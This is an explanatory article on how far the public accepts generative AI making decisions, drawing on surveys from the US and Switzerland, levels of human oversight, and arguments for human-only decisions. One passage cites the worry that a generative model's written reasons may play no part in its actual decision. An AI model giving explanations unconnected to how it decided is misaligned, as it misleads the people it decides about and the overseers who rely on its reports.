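# Public willingness to let generative AI make decisions instead of people, including decisions about confidential information

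## What it means to let generative AI decide

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images or code on request, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people use it to help them write or to answer questions, but companies, public bodies and private users have also begun to give it decisions, or plan to, such as which job applicants to interview, whether an insurance claim looks fraudulent, or which washing machine to buy. Handing a decision to someone or something else is called delegation, and researchers were studying how willingly people delegate to machines long before ChatGPT. Their results often seem to conflict. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because "AI", "decide" and "confidential" each have several meanings, and people who reject AI decisions in one sense may well accept them in another.

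### Chatbots, agents and the older scoring systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from existing data and creates new content that reflects them. Its simplest form, the chatbot, only gives answers, which change nothing until a person or another program acts on them.

An AI agent is a generative AI system that carries out tasks with tools and data, such as sending messages or making purchases. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from earlier generative models in that they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. For example, generative AI can draft a travel plan, while an agent can also make the booking and check that the trip does not clash with anything else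 in the diary (*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act draws this distinction less sharply. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act does not define "agent", and its definition of an AI system covers predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

Much of the research on whether people accept machine decisions concerns scoring systems, which are older and simpler than generative AI. A scoring system is a formula that takes a fixed list of facts and returns a number. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. In several of its experiments, the algorithm was a statistical model that predicted a business school student's class rank from eight facts in their application, including test scores and work experience. Anyone could later check the forecast against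 the student's real rank.

A formula of that kind cannot read a covering letter, answer a question or write to anybody. Generative AI can, but it has faults of its own. In a 2026 report on AI agents, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that agents may inherit generative AI's tendency to make up facts and state wrong answers with confidence. It also notes that traditional software typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, whereas an agent might generate different ways of reaching the same goal. A person's trust in a credit score therefore does not show that they would trust an agent.

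Survey questions seldom distinguish generative AI from AI in general. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, told their Swiss respondents that AI means software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. Their examples included Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but no chatbot. Answers to such questions are evidence of attitudes to AI in general, perhaps influenced by headlines about ChatGPT, and only indirect evidence of whether people would let a generative model decide.

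### Four levels of control

Letting AI decide is one end of a scale. Baumann and colleagues offered their respondents four levels of AI involvement, from a person working without AI to AI working without a person. One of their scenarios, in which a bank uses an applicant's credit history to decide on a loan, shows how the levels differ.

| Level of control | Who decides | Who can change the result | Who sees the credit history |
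|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only decision | The loan officer | The officer, or a colleague who reviews the case | Bank staff |
| AI-assisted human decision | The loan officer, with a recommendation from the AI system | The officer, who can ignore the recommendation | Bank staff, the AI system and possibly the company that runs it |
| AI decision with human oversight | The AI system | The officer, who checks the decision and can overturn it | Bank staff, the AI system and possibly the company that runs it |
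| AI-only decision | The AI system | Nobody, unless the applicant complains and the bank reopens the case | The AI system and possibly the company that runs it |

Suppose the applicant wants to buy a car, and her history contains two missed payments from a year when she was out of work. In a human-only decision, the officer reads the file, perhaps rings her to ask about that year, and decides. Strictly, this level leaves no room for AI, so a file that already contains a score from a machine-learning model arguably falls outside it. In an AI-assisted human decision, the system reads the same file and recommends a refusal because of the missed payments, but the officer can still ring her, disagree and approve the loan. In an AI decision with human oversight, the system has already refused the loan when the officer opens the case, and his job is to check the refusal and step in if it is wrong.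 In an AI-only decision, the system refuses the loan and sends her a letter that nobody at the bank has read.

The two middle levels are easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. If AI only advises, the application remains undecided, whereas if AI decides and he oversees, the refusal stands. In a busy office this difference can shrink, because an officer may accept every recommendation he receives, which in practice leaves the decision to the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny as automation bias.

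Common labels also leave it unclear who decides. Baumann and colleagues use "human in the loop" when the person keeps the main authority to decide, and "human on the loop" when the person supervises the AI system and can correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a human in the loop as someone who reviews and approves actions before they take effect. By that definition, an officer who signs off each AI refusal before it goes out is in the loop, even though he fits the level at which AI decides and a person checks. The four names in the table are clumsier, but they make clear who does what.

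People also value being able to change a result for its own sake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A survey that asks only who decides, and not who can correct the decision, misses something respondents care about.

Human control shrinks step by step from the top row of the table to the bottom, but exposure of the applicant's data, shown in the last column, jumps at the first step, when the AI system receives the file. From then on, the company that runs the system may also hold the file, even if the officer keeps the final say. Fewer people read the file at the AI-only level than at any other. An applicant who mainly fears a wrong decision therefore has reason to want a person involved, while one who mainly fears that a neighbour who works at the branch will read about her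 debts might prefer the AI system.

Agents complicate the scale because one task can contain many decisions, each with its own level of human control. The ICO describes how early agents could handle recruitment by writing the job description, filtering applicants, holding first interviews by chatbot and booking later ones. If a manager then meets three finalists and picks one, a person has decided among those three. But if nobody checked the filter, AI alone rejected everyone else, even though the company could truthfully say that a person chose the new employee.

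### About you, for you, or about somebody else

Surveys also mix three situations in which people have quite different things at stake.

AI may make decisions about you, such as leaving you off an employer's shortlist or refusing you a bank loan. You did not choose to have AI decide and may not even know that it did. The organisation that chose to use it keeps the savings, while you bear much of the harm if it makes a mistake.

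People can let AI make decisions on their own behalf. The ICO imagines a shopping agent that connects to its owner's bank account, checks whether a large purchase fits the month's budget, times it to catch a discount and perhaps negotiates with the seller. A more serious example would be an AI choosing between two treatments at a patient's request. In such cases, the person picks the system and can set limits or switch it off, and most of the gain or loss is theirs.

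Or your organisation may let AI make decisions about other people. In another of the regulator's examples, an insurer's AI agent reads claim records, flags possible fraud and recommends what to pay. The insurer might then let it settle small claims alone. The claims handler who works with the agent doesn't lose money when it makes a mistake, though she may have to explain the mistake to an angry customer. The file contains that customer's confidential information, but the customer had no say in letting the agent handle the claim.

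Someone can welcome an agent that clears her backlog at work and object to one that rejects her own claim without contradiction. Survey questions often don't specify which role respondents should imagine. When Baumann and colleagues asked who should decide whether "a person" gets a loan, respondents could picture themselves as the applicant, the banker or a customer whose savings the bank is lending out.

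### Two meanings of a decision about confidential information

Confidential information is information that a person or organisation expects, or has a duty, to keep from others, such as health records, passwords and trade secrets. European and UK data protection law gives its strictest protection to "special category data", which includes data on health, religion and ethnicity. A "decision about confidential information" can mean two things.

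One is a decision that uses confidential information but is about something else. The loan decision is an example, and so is the decision an AI system at a doctor's surgery makes when it reads a patient's blood results and decides whether she needs an appointment this week.

The other decision is what to do with the information: whether to keep it, use it again or pass it on, and to whom. Say you ask your AI assistant to move Thursday's meeting with your manager. The assistant can see in your calendar that the meeting clashes with a hospital appointment. Its email to your manager could mention the hospital, cite a personal matter, or give no reason. When it writes the email, the assistant decides how much of your medical information to share, even though you never asked it to make that decision.

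Questions about sharing confidential information arise constantly with AI agents but rarely with scoring systems, which only return a number. In the summary of its *Tech futures* report, the ICO stresses that the choice of data and tools an agent can reach "really matters", and it counts systems with no means of controlling the further sharing of information as badly built. The regulator also warns of unintended use or inference of special category data. A bank's agent that reads an applicant's statements could infer her religion from a monthly gift to a mosque. If it then records her religion in the file, it has made a decision about confidential information that has no bearing on whether she can repay.

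Making a bad decision and leaking information are also separate risks, since an AI system can make a good loan decision and still leak the applicant's file. Most of the seven scenarios that Baumann and colleagues gave their respondents involve personal data, but none is about deciding whom to share it with. People willing to let AI make decisions based on a medical record may not be willing to let it decide who else can read the record.

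### What people say, what people do, and what they prefer

Stated willingness is what people say in a survey they would accept, which is what the Swiss survey measured. Observed willingness is what people do when they can hand over a real decision or real data. Dietvorst and colleagues measured this by having participants forecast the success of real business students and then choose whether their own estimates or the statistical model's would determine a cash bonus, which paid a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

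The term "algorithm aversion" comes from those experiments and means preferring a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine's is at least as good. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human.

Algorithm appreciation is the reverse, a preference for a machine's judgement over a human's of the same quality. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) coined the term in *Algorithm Appreciation*, after experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included estimating a number from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their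 forecasts less accurate.

The findings are compatible because taking advice from a machine is a smaller step than letting it replace your own judgement, and seeing it fail changes people's willingness to rely on it. van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, add that whether people favour or avoid an algorithm often depends on what they know about it or the subject. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* summary raises the possibility that people judge differently when deciding for others than for themselves, but leaves it for future research.

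Both terms apply only where there is a standard for judging the decision. The business students' actual ranks were known, so it was possible to say that the model did better and that people were wrong to avoid it. Nobody can score the email about the hospital appointment that way. And a patient who refuses an AI diagnosis because she does not want a technology company to hold her records is not showing algorithm aversion, since she may believe that the diagnosis would be correct.

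*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on review work suggesting that people prefer systems with limited agency that act as advisers, and that they favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves the outcome. There are three main views on whether they are right to favour it. Some people think only humans should decide, without AI. Others think AI may advise but a person must have the final say. A third group would let AI decide, with or without a person checking.

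## How many people would let AI decide, and which decisions

Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. They published the results in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the latest report from their National AI Opinion Monitor. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on these decisions without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% want no AI involved, depending on the decision. Others would let AI assist but not decide, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

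In the same survey, 72% of people had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Even if everyone willing to let AI decide on loans were a daily user, more than six in ten daily users would still be unwilling.

Days earlier, from 26 to 29 June, YouGov had asked 1,126 adult US citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. The most accepted tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering their phone calls and messages, each of which 28% said they would definitely or probably allow. Deciding whether they get a mortgage or loan followed at 25%. Flying a passenger plane they were on met the strongest opposition, with 65% saying they definitely would not allow it.

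In a third survey from the same summer, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults about eight healthcare tasks (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). For translating for a patient, 26% would let AI work on its own, 52% would accept it if a person did a final review, and 12% want no AI. For decisions on health insurance claims, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% want no AI. Roughly four in ten accept some role for AI in claims, so a little over a third must want it with a human review.

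Pew's middle option could cover either of the two middle levels of control, because it's unclear who decides when there is a "final review". The report's title refers to humans making final calls, which suggests that a human decides with AI advice, but respondents may have had either level in mind.

All three surveys asked about "AI", whereas *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked about generative AI by name. The survey, from October 2025, first explained to 2,519 US adults that generative AI creates new content such as images, text or music. 22% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, 53% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The question was about ability, and someone who agreed might still want a person to decide.

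Answers seem to depend a little on whether a poll asks about "AI" or "generative AI". Among the same respondents, 49% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 40% said the same of generative AI. Some pollsters combine the two. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes AI as technology that does human tasks "such as creating text, images, and making decisions", which covers both ChatGPT and a credit-scoring formula.

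### Why 25% and under 10% can both be right

YouGov's 25% for loans and Rutgers' figure of under 10% come from the same country, and Rutgers began interviewing only six days after YouGov finished. Opinion would not shift 15 points in that time without very large news. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, since YouGov reports a margin of error of 3.8 points.

YouGov asked respondents how willing they were to let AI decide, from definitely to definitely not, while Rutgers included the option that AI should assist without making the final call. Someone who would prefer a loan officer with AI advice but could accept AI deciding alone could consistently answer that she probably would let AI decide in the YouGov survey and that AI should assist in the Rutgers one. YouGov measured what people would accept, while Rutgers measured what they want.

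The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues shows how much the answer options can matter, because it put both kinds of question to the same people about the same seven decisions. In 2023, 32% of answers called it rather or definitely acceptable for an AI system to make the decision. When respondents had to pick the best way to make it, only 7% of answers went to AI alone. Another 26% went to AI deciding while a person checks, which brings the total to 33%, almost the same as the share that called an AI decision acceptable. The Swiss question on acceptability left human oversight open, whereas YouGov's ruled it out, so some Swiss respondents probably pictured a person in the background. The 25-point gap in Switzerland is therefore best read as a high estimate of the effect of the answer options alone.

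Pew's result points the same way. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news report that describes the method. Rutgers and YouGov both relied on people who had signed up to take surveys, and then weighted them to resemble the population. Pew's very different sample, with a middle option on offer, still produced only 5% for AI alone on insurance claims. Low numbers seem to go with the middle option more than with the kind of sample. (They don't follow from it automatically, as the 26% for translation shows.)

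YouGov may have reached more AI enthusiasts than Rutgers did, but that could explain only part of the 15-point gap between their results on the loan question. In YouGov's survey, 52% of daily AI users were willing to let AI negotiate a purchase, compared with 8% of people who never use AI. If the two groups were equally far apart on the loan question, a 15-point gap would require about 61% of YouGov's sample to be daily users, 34 points more than the 27% Rutgers found. With that many daily users, more than 31% of YouGov's whole sample would have been willing to let AI negotiate, but the actual figure was 28%.

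Careless answering might widen the gap between the YouGov and Rutgers results a little more. Two of YouGov's answer options count as a yes but only one of Rutgers' does, so people who click at random raise YouGov's total more. In the first Swiss survey, about one person in ten failed a simple attention check. If one in ten clicked at random in the American surveys too, that would add two or three points to the gap.

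Another difference is that YouGov asked respondents about their own loans, while Rutgers asked about loan decisions in general. It is hard to guess how this affected the results, because some people will accept a risk for themselves that they wouldn't impose on others, and some will do the reverse.

The answer options probably account for most of the gap, perhaps ten points or more, and the samples for a few points. To confirm this, one pollster would need to put each question to a random half of the same sample. Until then, YouGov's figure is more useful to a bank estimating how many customers would tolerate automated lending, and Rutgers' is more useful to a legislator trying to learn what voters want.

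Adding a "not sure" option can create a false trend in the same way. In 2022, the news site IT-Online reported, Pew found 60% of Americans uncomfortable with their own healthcare provider relying on AI and 39% comfortable. In 2026 it found 60% uncomfortable, 30% comfortable and 10% not sure. The 2022 figures add up to 99%, so the earlier question almost certainly didn't offer "not sure". People who chose it in 2026 might well have said "comfortable" in 2022 without that option, which would explain the nine-point drop in comfort.

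Opposition varies much less with the wording of the question than support does. In January, 62% of respondents in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, and 18% said they should. When YouGov repeated the question in April for *AI Usage* (2026), 59% were opposed and 18% were in favor. In May, 63% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) said they would trust only a human provider to adjust medicines. Including Pew's 60%, these four results come from three quite different questions and are all within about four points of each other. Some of that agreement must be luck, but a majority of Americans seem to have a settled objection to AI running their medical treatment, while the answers of the rest depend more on how the question is worded.

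### Which decisions people refuse

Comparing decisions across surveys has the same problem, so it is safer to rank them within one survey. The table shows the share of YouGov's respondents in June 2026 who definitely would not let AI do each thing. YouGov asked some questions only of workers or only of parents of children under 18, and those questions may not all have ruled out human oversight, so small differences between groups mean little.

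| What AI would do | Who answered | Definitely would not |
|---|---|---|
| Assign their daily tasks and set their schedule | Workers | 31% |
| Evaluate their job performance | Workers | 42% |
| Monitor their productivity and report to their manager | Workers | 43% |
| Decide whether they get a raise or promotion | Workers | 49% |
| Decide whether to hire them | All adults | 55% |
| Represent them in a legal dispute | All adults | 55% |
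| Drive them and their family on the highway | All adults | 57% |
| Choose military targets and fire weapons | All adults | 57% |
| Decide their child's medical treatment | Parents | 58% |
| Watch their child when they can't | Parents | 60% |
| Decide whether to lay off them or a coworker | Workers | 61% |
| Fly a passenger plane they are on | All adults | 65% |
| Be their child's main friend or companion | Parents | 69% |

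The most accepted tasks, which are not in the table, are the purchase, the messages, the loan and some of the tasks that parents were asked about. Among parents, 46% would let AI monitor their child's phone and alert them to problems, 40% would let it tutor their child, and 39% would let it grade schoolwork.

The most obvious feature of the decisions people refuse to give AI is the risk of severe, irreversible harm, as with planes, weapons, cars and medical treatment. Workplace decisions show a similar but weaker pattern, and the answers are useful for comparison because the same workers answered every question. While 31% opposed letting AI set the week's schedule, where a mistake lasts only a week, 61% opposed letting it choose who loses their job.

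The Swiss answers fall in a similar order. Respondents were most willing to accept AI for spotting fake news on a social network and setting liability insurance premiums, and least willing for releasing prisoners, stopping a patient's therapy and choosing whom to interview for a job. Only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight for stopping therapy. Loans fell in between. Baumann and colleagues scored the preferred level of control from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a person alone), and in 2023 loans averaged 2.81 and insurance premiums 2.58.

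People's willingness to let AI decide seems to depend more on the stakes than on the industry. Within insurance, Swiss respondents were fairly relaxed about AI setting a premium, while Americans were very reluctant to let it rule on a health insurance claim. A wrong premium costs money, but the customer can shop around, whereas a refused claim can mean going without treatment. The two surveys differ in too many other ways to prove that the stakes explain the gap.

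Stakes alone cannot explain these preferences, however. Parents refuse AI as their child's main friend more firmly than as a babysitter, though a child seems likelier to get hurt during babysitting. They may feel that friendship should come from a person, however well a machine does it. Baumann and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people trusted algorithms less on subjective tasks. This could help explain why hiring ranks close to prison release in their results, even though a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Doubts about fairness could also help explain it. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring poll, 32% of US adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, 23% to make ethical decisions, and 47% to provide accurate information.

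The surveys only partly support the idea that people are more willing to let AI act for them than judge them. Letting AI negotiate a purchase is relatively popular, but 55% would definitely refuse to let it represent them in court, where it would also be acting for them. Nearly as many people would let AI judge them in a loan decision as would let it negotiate a purchase.

The ranking also doesn't follow how private the information is. An assistant that answers your messages reads much of what you would want to keep private, and a translator at a doctor's surgery hears the patient's symptoms, yet both are among the tasks people most readily hand over. People are less willing to let AI fly a plane, which requires no private information. But none of these questions kept the decision the same while changing the information, so the ranking doesn't show that people are indifferent to confidentiality.

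### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it did. Respondents chose the way they thought best to make each of the seven decisions, and the table gives the averages across all seven.

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only decision | 18.0% | 25.5% |
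| AI-assisted human decision | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decision with human oversight | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI-only decision | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for human-only decisions rose 7.5 points after the generative AI boom, and more than half of that gain came from a drop in support for AI decisions with human oversight. Few people wanted AI to decide alone before or after the boom, and the fall in their share is small enough to be chance. By 2023, about 40% wanted only people involved in the most serious decisions, such as releasing prisoners or stopping therapy.

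Because the two samples contain different people, comparing them can show that the population's answers shifted, provided both samples represent it equally well, but not who changed their mind. A rise of 7.5 points might mean that 7.5% of the Swiss switched to preferring human-only decisions and nobody switched away, or that 15% switched to that view and 7.5% switched away.

The two surveys also cannot show why acceptance fell. Baumann and colleagues are rightly cautious, saying only that the generative AI boom "is associated with" lower acceptance. Swiss news coverage of AI roughly tripled over the period, and parliament took up the subject. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, but only 45% had tried it. Many were therefore reacting to what they had read about generative AI, and some to other events of those 17 months. There is no comparable country without a ChatGPT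 launch to compare Switzerland with.

Re-interviewing the same people solves part of this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. But individuals' answers changed quite a lot. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. Some of that is real change of mind and some is people answering loosely. Following individuals also reduced the uncertainty around the change in the overall share from about 4.8 points either way to 3.7.

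In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in both late 2024 and August 2026. But it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026), so they have not simply followed the Swiss decline. The share rating AI better than humans has risen since 2023 on only one task, homework help, from 26% to 29%. On hiring recommendations, the share who think AI does worse than people hardly changed. Pew found the public as evenly split as in 2022 on whether AI will improve patients' health, with 37% expecting better outcomes and 36% worse. None of these surveys repeated the Swiss question with its four levels of control, so their results cannot extend the table to 2026. They do show that a large rise in AI use has not brought a matching rise in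 approval.

### Who is more willing

Willingness to let AI make decisions is more strongly associated with using AI than with anything else pollsters have measured. YouGov found that 47% of people who use AI at least daily would let it choose the news they see, compared with 4% of those who never use it. Among workers, 59% of daily users would let AI evaluate their performance, compared with 8% of non-users. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that daily users' answers differed from those of the country as a whole by 20 to 40 percentage points on nearly every question.

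People who like AI are more likely to take it up, so a single survey can't show whether using it builds trust or whether the rest of the public will come to trust it too. Users' greater trust is unlikely to come from knowing more about AI. When Rutgers asked respondents to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, daily users got 49% right and the average respondent 48%, about what guessing would give, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. The gap between users and non-users disappears on privacy. Annenberg found that 69% of heavy users expect AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, against 68% of people who had not used it in the past month.

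In Switzerland in 2022, people aged 40 to 64 were less accepting of AI decisions than people under 40, but by 2023 that gap had closed. In May 2024, older Americans were more uncomfortable than younger ones with AI in job interviews, loans and tenant screening, according to Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*.

In healthcare, at least, the pattern has now reversed. Among adults under 30, 23% would be comfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, compared with 34% of those over 65 (Pasquini 2026, *Appendix* to Pew's healthcare report). The share of under-30s who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while older people grew more hopeful. Yet in YouGov's June survey, 23% of young adults had told a chatbot a problem or secret they had told nobody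 else, compared with 13% of all adults. People can confide in a chatbot and still not want AI used in their treatment.

People with more education and money are more willing to accept AI almost everywhere. In Pew's survey, 41% of people with a postgraduate degree would be comfortable with a doctor using AI, compared with 30% of all adults. Among upper-income Americans, 86% are open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. In YouGov's January poll, 59% of people in households earning $100,000 or more were content for AI tools to offer investment advice, compared with 33% of those in households earning under $50,000.

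The Swiss education gap widened after ChatGPT because graduates' views held fairly steady while everyone else's became more negative. The gap between people with a degree and people with only general schooling is still modest, at about 0.3 on a five-point scale. One possible reason for these gaps is that richer and better-educated people have less to fear from automated decisions, since they are more likely to get a loan, for example, and can more easily contest a refusal. The surveys did not test this explanation.

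Women are warier than men, particularly about medicine. In the United States, 24% of women would be comfortable with a doctor using AI, compared with 36% of men. In Switzerland, the gap between men and women on medical decisions grew between 2022 and 2023. Ethnic differences in the United States can be even larger. For insurance claims, 65% of Asian Americans accept some role for AI, compared with 40% of White Americans. The figure for Asian Americans, from Pew, covers only those who speak English and doesn't show what people in Asia think.

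There is much less evidence from other countries on whether people want humans or AI to decide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together surveys from more than 30 countries, but its comparisons cover general sentiment, jobs and trust in institutions. People can feel positive about AI and still want a judge to decide on parole. Baumann and colleagues mention an earlier British survey in which people saw more benefit than cause for concern, whereas the Swiss saw more cause for concern. The British survey covered a much wider range of uses, including virtual assistants, and was conducted before ChatGPT's release.

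In Switzerland, French speakers are less willing than German speakers to accept AI decisions, and they grew more sceptical about medical decisions between the two surveys. Since attitudes differ between language groups even within one small country, American percentages are a poor guide to British, European or Asian ones. One survey in London, Warsaw or Tokyo with Rutgers' answer options would add more than another American poll.

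## The case for decisions made only by people

Around half of Americans want no AI involved in decisions such as loans and parole. Some may object only because they think AI isn't good enough yet, so better AI should win them over. Others think people should make certain decisions however good AI becomes. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He meant decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and he warned that a person on a target list or in a border control database may become "a mere data point".

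He then said, more mildly, that such decisions must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight. An AI system that makes decisions while a person checks them would meet that standard, but it would break the rule against delegating. He was stricter about lethal force in his encyclical of May 2026, writing that the decision to use it "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026).

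Legal limits on automated decisions also leave room for AI advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq calls this the most important version so far of a right to a human decision. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) describes a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a computed risk score may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Someone who wants no AI involvement at all is therefore asking for more than either rule requires, and needs an argument against AI advice as well as AI decisions.

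### Being understood by whoever decides

One argument goes back to Plato, who compared two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor rushes from patient to patient, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The free doctor asks questions, learns from the patient, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, likens the slave doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data. It may well cure you, but you have no part in the cure. His subject is judges, but the argument can be put more generally:

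1. Whoever decides something that matters greatly to you owes you a decision that takes in your circumstances and rests on reasons you could follow and dispute.
2. Only someone who can grasp those reasons can give you such a decision.
3. AI systems find statistical patterns and do not grasp reasons.
4. So a person should decide.

Other writers defend the first premise without relying on Plato. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

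For the third premise, Tasioulas uses an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. It could be right nearly every time without using any feature of the wolf itself. He wrote mainly about systems like this, whose workings are hard to explain. Generative AI partly avoids that difficulty because it can produce reasons in plain language. But he also worries that the stated reasons may have played no part in producing the decision, and this worry fits generative AI well. He calls such a justification "fool's gold". A model could refuse a benefit claim because of something its written explanation never mentions.

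The argument can also count against AI advice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a generative AI tool to read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if he agrees. If he disagrees, he revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Formally, a human still makes the decision with AI assistance, but it is hard to see how anyone could understand a disputed dismissal in five minutes. Agreeing also takes much less work than disagreeing, so the claimant may receive reasons that no person has worked through.

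One objection is that human deciders are often no better. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system, which assigns cases to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, so an applicant assigned to the first judge was hardly getting a decision based on her circumstances. Judges' written reasons can also be rationalisations. Huq adds that where people and machine-learning tools can do the same task, the tools will often make fewer errors. He cites research suggesting that machine forecasts could cut repeat offending among domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. He also describes how in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found far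 fewer.

Ordinary people seem to take this objection seriously when something reminds them of it. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered experiment with more than 11,000 respondents in seven EU countries and the UK. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, with AI systems doing the hiring and with human recruiters, in random order. Those asked about AI first were more worried about human recruiters, and those asked about human recruiters first were less worried about AI. The university doesn't give the size of these effects, so they could be small, and the question covered AI systems in general, not generative AI specifically. Still, the experiment suggests that some of the support for human-only decisions comes from people who haven't considered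 the human alternative.

Tasioulas has two replies. The first is that a human judge could at least decide for the right reasons, which leaves some hope, but this is little comfort to an asylum seeker in front of the 5% judge. The second, stronger reply is that people want more from a decision than accuracy and consistency, and that being heard is valuable in itself. Defenders of human-only decisions must then say how many extra wrong refusals they would accept so that people are heard, and Tasioulas leaves that question open. The objection is also weak where it claims that machines treat identical cases identically. That is true of a fixed formula, but a generative model can answer the same question differently at different times.

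People also put up with many rules that leave no room for understanding. Nobody checks whether a particular 17-year-old is wise enough to vote, and speed cameras catch drivers whatever their reasons for speeding. Tasioulas's account of law answers this objection well. Following the legal theorist Lon Fuller, he says that laws must be public, clear and known in advance, and that officials must actually follow them, so that people can plan their lives around them. The voting age meets these requirements, but a pattern that a model learned from a hundred thousand old files does not, because nobody announced it and nobody could have planned for it. This argument is much weaker against a generative model that only applies a published rule to a file.

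Being understood also means giving up some privacy. A loan officer who understands why an applicant missed two payments learns that she lost her job, and perhaps that she was ill. The argument gives no reason to keep confidential information away from AI as such, because it concerns how the decision-maker treats you, not who holds the file afterwards.

### Somebody to blame

The second argument is shorter:

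1. When a decision does serious harm, somebody should have to answer for it, and the person harmed should be able to blame them.
2. It makes no sense to blame a machine, which cannot commit itself to a decision or stand behind it.
3. So if a machine decides, the person harmed has nobody to blame.

Leo XIV expressed a similar fear in his October address. He opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which he said would risk "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity".

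Tasioulas says that a judge, unlike a machine, commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to her ruling as the right application of it. Even a litigant who thinks she got it wrong can value her taking responsibility for it. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even though they know the human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have a point, because being judged by a fellow human who must answer for the judgement is a form of respect.

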